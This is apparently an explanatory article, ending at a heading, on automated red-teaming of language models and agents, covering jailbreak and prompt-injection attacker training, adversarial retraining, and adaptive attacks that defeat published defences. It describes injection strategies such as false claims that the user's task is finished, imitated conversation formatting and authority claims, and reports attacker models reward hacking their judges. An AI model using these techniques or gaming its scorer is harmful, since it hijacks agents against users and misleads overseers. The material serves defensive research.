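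The results against Claude don't show that Jailbreak-Zero is more than three times as good as AutoRedTeamer, because the number of tries and the judging differed. Such differences can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that a rewriting attack beat a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points on Vicuna when it could draw up to 25 replies per request and the template only one. When they allowed each attack at most five replies and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the template won by 50 points.

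The attacker was less successful when it worked from fourteen written policies. On average, 21% of its prompts worked on a small Llama model, by the strict standard that all five replies to a prompt had to be unsafe. Hu and colleagues then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had scored well. When they chose training prompts for success alone, the rate rose to 56%, but the attacker's prompts covered slightly fewer topics than before. When they removed near-duplicates from the training set and favoured prompts that resembled real users' messages, the rate was 48% and the number of topics increased by more than half.

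Training on nine of the policies also made the attacker two to four times as successful on policies it had not practised. This benefit shrank with more than 3,000 examples per policy, as the attacker began to specialise. Two rounds of safety training on the defender reduced an attacker's success rate from 48% to 39%, with the attacker retraining after each round.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods improve whatever the scorer measures. The scorer is often a language model, and an attacker can earn a high score by fooling it. Getting the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker that had to make a defender output a target string and learned to repeat the string until the defender echoed it.

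Liu and colleagues ran into subtler cases at the bank. One of their attackers had to disguise a piece of personal data, such as a phone number, so that a detector would miss it. An attack that left the number out would also get past the detector and earn the same reward, so the program now checks that the exact value is present before giving any credit. The judge also marked some replies as breaking the targeted rule when they had not. Technical faults can look like successful attacks too, so the program counts an empty reply as a failure and leaves it out of training.

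An attacker can appear to succeed because of the judge's mistakes, even if it has learned nothing about the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful. If its errors are independent, an attacker that collects a hundred harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and resubmits it up to 10,000 times. On one small model, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful of the attacks tested, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false successes.

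The same researchers had people check 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. The people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this collection, did little better than chance. This result doesn't show how well judges do in general, because the collection left out the plain refusals that they handle easily. It contained only replies that were harmful or had already misled one judge, but these are the replies an attacker's search brings to the top. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

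Crude scorers can make much larger errors. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back. With four tries at each request, a scorer that looked only for phrases of refusal counted 96.0% of the requests as successes. Another scorer, a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 2.7%. The researchers read one model's replies and found that 31 out of 50 only translated the request back into English.

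Researchers have several ways to limit the damage from judge errors. Samvelyan and colleagues had their judge compare two replies, which is harder to exploit than scoring one. They measured final success with two models that had not chosen the winners. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Narrower or more varied questions may also help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found little reward hacking when the attacker pursued many goals with a judge for each, and more when it pursued one goal against a fixed detector.

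Judges also miss real successes, which may matter more to a developer. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with a panel of three experts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, wrongly flagged only 7% of harmless replies but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. They still chose it for their benchmark, which was reasonable because false alarms would exaggerate an attack's power. But an attacker model searching for weaknesses gets no reward for successes its judge misses, so it may abandon the strategy that produced them. Perez and colleagues suggest setting the judge to flag more replies, which leaves people with more false alarms to check.

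## How found attacks are used to retrain a model

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. A list of successful attacks shows a developer where the model went wrong, but before training on it, the developer has to decide what the model should have done instead and how to reward it for doing that.

### From attacks to training data

An attacker model writes many attacks while it is being trained. Researchers who only want to measure a defence discard these and test the defence with the finished attacker, but developers who want training data keep the attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure for agents that read untrusted material. The attacker model writes an injection, a program plants it in a simulated email or web page, and the agent starts the user's task. If the agent carries out the attacker's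 task, the program saves both tasks and the injection. A few hundred training steps can yield thousands of these records.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a contract to a stranger. If the agent forwards the contract, the developer adds the injected instruction to the training set. The developer then runs the same agent on the same inbox without the injected instruction and records each step as an example of good behaviour, so nobody has to write one by hand.

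In a jailbreak, the user's request is itself the problem, so there is no innocent version to record. A person or, often, another model has to write a safe reply. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) have their attacker model write an attack, a harmful answer and a safe answer together. A filter then discards attacks that don't ask for anything harmful.

### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning makes the recorded good behaviour more likely. For an agent, training tries to minimise

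L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aₜ | H′ₜ)

where θ stands for the agent's weights, aₜ is the action from the clean recording at step t, H′ₜ is everything in the agent's context at that step, including the injection, and π_θ is the probability the agent gives to the action. The loss is small when the agent would carry on as if the injection were not there. For a jailbreak, the words of the safe reply take the place of the actions. StruQ, an early defence against prompt injection, trains a model this way. The drawback is that the agent only ever practises the recorded steps. If it later takes a different step of its own, it has had no practice at recovering.

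Preference training also uses the bad behaviour. Each example has a good reply y⁺ and a bad reply y⁻ to the same input x. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a difference between the replies. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the good reply, compared with where it started, by more than that of the bad one. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama that resists many injections, came out of this kind of training.

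In reinforcement learning, the agent acts for itself and a program scores the outcome. He and colleagues use the reward

r = U × (1 − H)

where U is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and H is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The reward is therefore 1 only if the agent did what the user wanted and not what the attacker wanted. An agent that forwards the contract and then writes a perfect summary gets 0, and so does an agent that stops work when it reaches the suspicious email. On tasks without an attack, the reward is simply U. The program runs the agent several times on the same task and makes the actions in the better runs more likely.

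Stopping early and obeying the attacker both score 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between two mistakes that need opposite corrections. It also applies to a whole run, which can have many steps, so it doesn't directly show which step went wrong. He and colleagues suggest that this is one reason agents sometimes learn to give up whenever a document looks odd.

### A fixed set of attacks and the worst case

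All three objectives can run on a fixed set of attacks, which is the cheap way to do it. But those attacks beat the model as it was before training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a more demanding goal. They worked on neural networks that classify images, which an attacker can fool by changing the pixels very slightly. Their objective is

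min_θ E [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, S the set of changes the attacker may make, and E the average over images. The inner part, the maximum, searches for the change that does the most damage to the network as it currently is. The outer part, the minimum, adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Since the weights have then changed, the search has to start again.

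A fixed set of damaging attacks comes from a single search against the model's old weights. The model can learn to resist every attack in the set and still be vulnerable to others that further searching would have found. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. It attacks the original agent once and then retrains it, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after retraining.

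Developers of language models seldom carry out the full min-max procedure, partly because it takes so much computation. A tree search such as TAP can run an agent about 250 times on a single task. At that rate, searching all 560 tasks in the training set of He and colleagues would take about 140,000 runs, and the min-max objective requires a new search each time the weights change. OpenAI's GPT-Red comes closer to the full procedure by training the attacker and the defenders at the same time.

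The set S is a harder problem. For images, researchers can limit how much each pixel may change, which gives the objective a precise meaning. Someone who plants text in a web page can write anything, so whoever trains the defender has to choose a narrower set of attacks to search. A low loss on those attacks doesn't establish how well the defender resists others.

### When more successful attacks don't make a safer agent

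If the attacks have to come from a limited search, it seems sensible to use the attacker that succeeds most often. He and colleagues tested this with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Both methods address the problem that a strong defender blocks almost every attack, leaving the attacker almost no reward to learn from.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, dealt with this by training their attacker, RL-Hammer, against a weak model and a strong one together. An attack earns the full reward if it works on both models and part of it if it works on only one, so the attacker can learn from the weak model and apply what it learns to the strong one. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the attacker's original style, because it slowed learning. Perez and colleagues had used that kind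 of penalty to keep their attacker's questions varied. RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of test scenarios against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

PISmith makes more of each rare success. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, multiply the training signal from a successful attack by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − r̄) / τ

as long as the average success rate r̄ is below a threshold τ. With γ_max set to 5, a success counts three times as much as usual when the average is half the threshold, and the multiplier falls to 1 when the average reaches the threshold. They also pay the attacker a bonus for unpredictable word choice if its writing becomes too repetitive. This bonus is largest when hardly anything works and shrinks as successes become common.

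He and colleagues ran both attackers for 250 training steps on the 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a set of simulated agent tasks. The defenders were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Against Qwen, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The two were almost level against Llama, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the tasks and collected 1,783 injections, and RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and collected 1,671.

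The researchers then trained each model on each collection, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting agents on 40 tasks from another set, AgentDojo, using three attacks held out of training. ChatInject is static and imitates the formatting that separates the turns of a conversation. TAP and a genetic search, which builds new attacks from earlier ones, revise their attempts in response to what the agent does, and each had up to about 250 tries per task. The table gives the share of the 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

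| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four settings. The exception is Qwen with supervised fine-tuning.

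With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The gap for Qwen with reinforcement learning is eight tasks, but the other three gaps are only one or two. The Llama results also don't help much to answer the question, because PISmith had hardly been more successful than RL-Hammer against Llama. The experiment shows that an attacker can break twice as many training tasks without producing a reliably safer agent, but it is weak evidence that the extra attacks did harm.

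He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks, ten from each of AgentDojo's four areas (banking, Slack, travel and office work), from those on which a static attack had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B. They preferred cases in which the agent had also finished the user's task. This selection focuses a resource-intensive test on tasks where an attack is known to be possible, so the percentages are higher than they would be across all of AgentDojo. It also suits Qwen better than Llama. The genetic search succeeded against Llama on only 17.5% of these tasks even without any training, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning on either collection made Llama safer.

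### Many wordings, few strategies

The explanation from He and colleagues is mode collapse. In earlier attackers the collapse was easy to see, as when Perez and colleagues' attacker kept using the word "invisible". Here the wording varies but the strategy stays the same. For example, an attacker might write thousands of injections that all claim the user's task is already finished, and an agent trained on them may learn to resist only that strategy.

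RL-Hammer's developers, Wen and colleagues, saw signs of this. They tried four rewards for diversity, based on shared phrases or similarity of meaning, and the attacker often earned them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start. In some training runs, it ended up putting the same polite opening and closing sentences around every request, which a person could have copied without using the attacker model. PISmith's bonus has a related weakness because it rewards unpredictable words rather than new strategies. It also shrinks once an attack works, which is when the attacker is most likely to settle on that attack.

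To test the explanation, He and colleagues need to count strategies regardless of wording. Comparing whole injections doesn't work well, because details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the comparison. Instead, they have a language model read each successful injection and write a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out the particular task. Another model then converts each explanation into a list of numbers.

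Many of these explanations describe the same trick, and some describe a mixture. Dictionary learning reduces them to a small set of building blocks. It looks for the D and Γ that minimise

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

where each column of X represents one explanation, each column of D is a building block, and Γ records how much of each block goes into each explanation. The first term is small when the blocks reproduce the explanations accurately. The second penalises explanations that draw on many blocks at once, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used 32 blocks and had a language model name each one. One block is the false claim that the task is finished, and another presents the attacker's task as an item on the agent's to-do list.

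For a new injection, the program finds the blocks that best reproduce its explanation. A language model then grades how completely those blocks account for the way the injection works, and the program converts the grade to a score from 0 to 1. A reworded version of a familiar trick should score near 1 and a new trick near 0.

He and colleagues built a series of dictionaries from each attacker's successful attacks, with each dictionary adding the successes from another 25 training steps. They then measured how well each dictionary explained the held-out ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. So both attackers kept succeeding, but their later successes added little that resembled ChatInject.

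PISmith's falling score on this measure must partly reflect how the dictionary is built, because a growing collection of attacks cannot lose a strategy it once contained. He et al. suggest that frequent strategies crowd out rare ones when the number of blocks is fixed. They have not checked the grader against human judgements, and they don't claim that poor coverage is the only reason the trained agents differ.

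The same team had reported a similar problem a few months earlier in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B by supervised fine-tuning on static attacks and on attacks from RL-Hammer, which had concentrated on two templates. Afterwards, injections from one family not used in training succeeded in 30.7% of scenarios, up from 25.7%, although the average across all unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

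### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE uses the dictionary to change what the attacker earns. Alongside the ordinary reward for success, the attacker gets

r = success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0 and E is the score for how well the current dictionary explains the attack. A successful attack with an E of 0.1 earns 0.9. Every 25 steps the program rebuilds the dictionary, adding strategies that the old one explained poorly and keeping those from earlier rounds. If the new dictionary explains the same attack at 0.9, repeating it earns only 0.1, and the attacker can't get round this by returning to a trick it dropped a hundred steps ago. An attack that fails earns nothing however original it is, which discourages the attacker from writing nonsense.

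Repeating a trick still earns the ordinary reward, but the program compares attempts at the same task separately for each reward. If all six attempts succeed, the ordinary reward doesn't distinguish them, so training makes the more novel ones more likely.

With this reward, the attacker's coverage of ChatInject rose to about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The attacker also broke more training tasks than either rival, 70.54% on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama. He and colleagues then repeated the earlier experiment with its attacks as the training data. The worst result over the three held-out attacks was 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised fine-tuning for Qwen, and 10.0% and 5.0% for Llama. Each of these is lower than any result from the other two collections in the same setting.

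This is the best evidence so far that variety helps, but it doesn't isolate variety. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, at 8,299 injections for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, and the attackers drew different numbers of samples at each step. He and colleagues tested variety directly in their earlier paper, but the result is less impressive than it first looks. They divided an attacker's training into phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each. Over five phases, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% to 25% when the attacker had no reward for diversity, and fell from 50% to 20% when it had one. The runs ended only five points apart because the one with the reward had started from a much worse defender.

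The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender trains. Before every action, the agent has to write out whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned step serves something the user asked for. A judge model rewards it for doing this. The table shows the full method's results on the 40 tasks against attacks that are revised between attempts.

| Model | TAP, before and after | Genetic search, before and after |
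|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% → 2.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% → 5.0% | 92.5% → 10.0% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by their source, but the genetic search still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. After PIPETTE, the search hijacked it on four. Other trained defences did less well against the same search. The search succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against Meta SecAlign, which is built on the same Llama model, and on 30.0% against SecOPD, a defence for Qwen3.6-27B.

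Static attacks succeed even less often. He et al. tried five static attacks, once each, on 420 AgentDojo tasks. The average success rate fell from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 47.3% to 2.2% on GPT-OSS-20B. But Meta SecAlign also averaged below 1%, so static tests hardly distinguish a defence that fails on one task in eight under a genetic search from one that fails on one in forty.

The attackers in these tests had limits that a determined person would not have. Both searches used a model with 4 billion weights to write the injections, kept their published instructions unchanged, and had no hints about how PIPETTE works. Training and test tasks didn't overlap, but AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share some tools and some kinds of attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account.

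### Success rate and technique coverage

A dictionary learned from an attacker's own successes can make attackers hard to compare, since each attacker produces a different dictionary. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) instead use a fixed catalogue of 34 techniques for constructing an injection, grouped into six classes and subdivided into 132 variants. They measure the variety of an attacker's successful methods by technique coverage, the share of the catalogue for which it has at least one success, whereas attack success rate measures how many scenarios it can break.

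A method that breaks more scenarios can cover fewer attack techniques. AutoPI can either keep revising one strong opening attack or work through the catalogue, writing an injection for every variant. With up to 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, revising the opening attack broke 67.0% of scenarios and covered 20 techniques, while working through the catalogue broke 42.9% and covered 31. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke 87.4% within 100 attempts and covered 21 techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

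AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because the catalogue that guides its search is also used to measure the result. Damianakis and Psounis had a separate model label every attacker's successes from the text alone. When they compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead narrowed, with about 23 techniques against 17 for Climbing the Hill. Techniques missing from the catalogue also aren't counted.

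They justify the measure by arguing that a defender is only as strong as its resistance to the technique it handles worst, so a test that omits that technique will overstate the defender's strength. Searching harder doesn't necessarily make up for the omission. They cite results from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't use it enough.

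Gaps in training data can have the same effect. Damianakis and Psounis also cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted in. However, they did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so nobody yet knows how much its wider coverage would improve safety.

### The cost in ordinary tasks

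To measure how much less useful the training made their agents, He and colleagues gave them 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack in them and recorded the share that each agent completed.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on PISmith's attacks | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks | 54.6% | 29.9% |
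| Reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks | 58.8% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| Full PIPETTE method | 64.9% | 41.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduces task completion the most, although it had looked like the safer choice in the tests with attacks. Llama completed 39 of the 97 tasks before training and 15 after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. Many attacks require the agent to read a document and then use its tools correctly, so an agent that fails at most of its work is also difficult to hijack. Some of the robustness that Llama appeared to gain from fine-tuning may therefore be due to its reduced ability to complete tasks.

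Reinforcement learning did less harm in every case, as one would expect from a reward that requires the agent to finish the user's task. It still left both models below their starting point. He and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to the single score at the end of each run, and PIPETTE adds a reward for each token. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The program takes the tokens that the agent has just written and calculates how likely the agent would have been to write them under two different hints, one telling it to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. The extra reward for a token y is based on

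log [ π_θ(y | hint to ignore) / π_θ(y | hint to obey) ]

which is positive for tokens that fit the user's task better and negative for tokens that fit the attacker's. The agent has no hints when it is in use.

The researchers tested the parts of this training on Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the two written checks brought these figures to 2.4% and 60.8%, and adding the token reward brought them to 1.4% and 64.9%. Most of the protection against this attack therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning on a varied set of attacks, and the additions mainly helped the agent complete its tasks. With ChatInject in the data, the untrained agent finished the user's task 31.9% of the time, the agent trained with the outcome reward alone 45.5%,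 and the agent trained with all the parts 58.1%.

On clean tasks, Qwen3-4B went from 60 completed tasks to 63 and Llama from 39 to 40, gains small enough that they are better read as no loss than as an improvement. The larger models each lost one task, with Qwen3.6-27B falling from 93.8% to 92.8% and GPT-OSS-20B from 50.5% to 49.5%. Task completion can drop further under attack. When TAP attacked Qwen3.6-27B, the untrained agent finished the user's task in 97.5% of cases and the PIPETTE agent in 87.5%, though the untrained agent was often doing the attacker's task as well.

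### Repairing the reward model as well

A program can often check the outcome of an agent's task, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful requires judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that judgement comes from a reward model. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, retraining will make that reply more likely, no matter how good the collection of attacks is.

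Liang and colleagues designed ARES to look for mistakes in both the chatbot and the reward model used to train it. Its attacker builds each request from a harmful topic, a persona such as a security researcher, a goal such as writing a guide, and a tactic such as presenting the request as a case study. The chatbot answers, and a judge model rates the answer. The reward model also scores two answers the attacker prepared in advance, one harmful and one safe. In some cases the chatbot gives a harmful answer but the reward model scores such answers low, so further training can correct the chatbot. In others the chatbot answers safely but the reward model scores the harmful answer above the safe one. In the most serious cases, the chatbot answers harmfully and the reward model gives the harmful answer a high score.

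The repair starts with the reward model. A reward model usually learns from pairs by minimising

L(φ) = −log σ( r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻) )

where r_φ is the score it gives and y⁺ and y⁻ are the safe and harmful answers to request x, so that training pushes the safe answer's score above the harmful one's. ARES trains the reward model on the pairs it got wrong, mixed with general examples of helpfulness and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Only then does it train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, on the requests that had broken it, with the repaired reward model giving the scores. In the opposite order, the chatbot would learn from the faulty scores.

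The chatbot in the experiments was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The full repair raised its share of safe replies from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. When Liang and colleagues used 3,000 of ARES's attacks to retrain only the chatbot and not the reward model, the shares were 86% and 94%. That run used less data than the full repair, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap on HarmBench, since the full repair reached 91% there with 2,000 examples.

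In ARES, concentrating attacks on a model's weak points produced better training data than spreading them evenly, which complicates the case for coverage. ARES's attacker increasingly uses the topics, personas, goals and tactics that have worked. When the researchers made it choose evenly among them instead, the retrained chatbot was less safe, scoring 88% on HarmBench and 91% on StrongREJECT. ARES also caps how much weight any single item can gain and raises the weight of related items, so its attacker is less likely to end up repeating one trick than an attacker trained purely for success.

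Over-refusal rose slightly. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the chatbot wrongly refused 7% before the repair and 10% afterwards. Without the examples of harmless requests in the training data, it refused 19%, while its safety score on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen the worse chatbot. Leaving out the general examples of helpfulness lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 56% to 51%.

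Liang and colleagues then red-teamed the repaired system again. The share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% in the first round to 4.3% in the second. They describe most of the remaining failures as ambiguous requests, where pushing the rate lower would make the chatbot refuse too much. But the attacker builds its requests from a fixed list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so it will mostly produce attacks like those in the training data. The list covers single messages in plain language, and ARES was not designed to stop optimised strings such as those from GCG, or attacks that involve long conversations or tools.

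## What happens when attackers adapt to a trained defence

Once a developer has retrained and released a model, attackers can study it. Someone who wants the help-desk assistant's PIN can try the bedtime story, see that it no longer works, and look for an attack that does. A test with static attacks leaves out this search. It replays attacks written earlier, often against a different model, so a good score shows only that the new model resists those attacks.

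Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, put this in mathematical terms. They define the defence success rate against an attack method A as

DSR(A) = P[ L(x) ∉ D ]

where x is a prompt produced by A, L(x) is the model's reply and D is the set of unsafe replies. The attacker chooses the method, so the real strength of a defence is the lowest DSR(A) over all the methods an attacker could use. A test with one method gives only an upper limit. If a defence stops 98% of the attacks on a static list, its real strength could be anything from 98% down to zero.

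### The precedent of image classifiers

In computer vision, many defences published in the 2010s against tiny changes to an image's pixels looked strong when their developers tried the standard attacks of the day, but researchers later broke a number of them by adapting the attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that a number of defences had only obscured the gradient, which the usual attacks follow to find damaging changes. An attacker could still find those changes by estimating the gradient in another way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

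Adversarial training held up better, but only when it searched for new attacks throughout training, as the min-max objective requires. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, training on a fixed set of precomputed changes to inputs failed quickly once attackers adapted. Even when the search continued throughout training, it protected only against the kinds of change it had covered.

Automated attacks are a less reliable test of language models than of image classifiers. Programs that attack image classifiers need little compute and find attacks far more reliably than people do. Programs that attack language models, such as GCG, which uses gradients to search over tokens, are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people often find attacks more successfully. A language model can therefore withstand an automated attack because the attack is weak.

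### Training a model never to write "purple"

To test whether refusal training fails because harm is hard to define, Kim and colleagues chose an unambiguous rule: the model must never write the word "purple". They trained three small chat models by direct preference optimisation on 2,841 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. On 285 new questions, all three models avoided the word every time. GCG then found strings of tokens that, when added to the questions, brought the word back in at least 96.5% of answers.

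The researchers next tried adversarial training. They collected ten of these strings, added them at random to half of the training questions and trained the models further. They tested the retrained models on ten other strings that GCG had found before this training, and then ran GCG again on the retrained models. The table gives the share of answers that avoided the word.

| Retrained model | Ordinary questions | Unseen strings found against the earlier model | Strings found against the retrained model |
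|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

The training generalized, as the perfect score on the unseen, held-out strings would normally suggest, but only to other strings that exploited the old weights. GCG also produced the strings in the last column, and any catalogue of attacks would put them in the same class, but it had fitted them to the new weights.

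Adversarial training made the attacker's job harder. Against Llama-IT, GCG needed a 300-token string and 2,300 steps, compared with 100 tokens and 500 steps before. The attack failed on Llama-2-chat until the researchers dropped the conversation format used in its training. The attacker also had the models' weights, which users of most commercial models don't.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

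In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions applied the same reasoning to twelve published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacker hadn't just fooled the scorer.

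They used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they tried on only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker started from a model with no safety training. It made five attempts in a session, seeing the defender's reply and a score after each. The program ran 32 sessions per test item and updated the attacker's weights.
- The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro write eight new injections at a time, using earlier attempts and their results. Another model scored each from 1 to 10, and the program kept the best of several kinds. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
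- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the best automated result reported for each defence.

| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
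| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Some come from tests on harmful requests from HarmBench, and others from 80 simulated agent tasks from AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, an attack counted as a success if the agent did what the attacker wanted, even if the agent failed at the user's task.

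### How the trained defences failed

StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only in the part of its input reserved for them and to treat the rest as data. The reinforcement-learning attacker, which could add text only to the data, tried to make the model produce a chosen phrase. It succeeded every time, mostly by making its text look like the high-priority instructions that StruQ had trained the model to follow. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks by training a model to interrupt itself when it starts to produce harmful text. The same kind of attacker succeeded against it on all the HarmBench requests.

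Meta SecAlign is the most informative case because the researchers also tested the Llama model it is built on. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time. The researchers measured 5% with a standard static attack on their own selection of tasks, then ran the search attacker.

| Model, with no outside defence | Static attack | Search attack, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
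|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training removed six-sevenths of Llama's vulnerability as measured by the static test. Against the search attack, its main effect was to raise the number of queries needed from 14 to 37. That is more work for the attacker, but a program can make 37 queries in very little time.

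The genetic search by He and colleagues had hijacked a smaller version of Meta SecAlign on only one task in eight, even with far more tries than the 37 that Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed here. The tasks and the size of the defending model differed between the two tests, but so did the attacker, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than the small model that wrote He and colleagues' injections. Defences tested only against a small attacker model, including their own PIPETTE, may therefore do much worse against a strong one.

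Attackers could beat these defences by adjusting known strategies until one worked on the model in question. The search included encodings, other languages, unusual formats and text disguised as system records, and the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

### People compared with automated search

The contest and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios, each pairing an agent task with a particular model and defence. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Contestants as a group also tended to need fewer queries than the search.

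This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario, while the search had only one run. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved the search's results considerably, because they varied a lot from run to run.

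Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Contestants' injections against Gemini 2.5 Flash worked 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. This is probably because the people who attempted the two versions differed in skill or persistence, not because the filter helped them. A few beginners who keep trying can lower a success rate a great deal.

### Were the attackers unrealistically strong?

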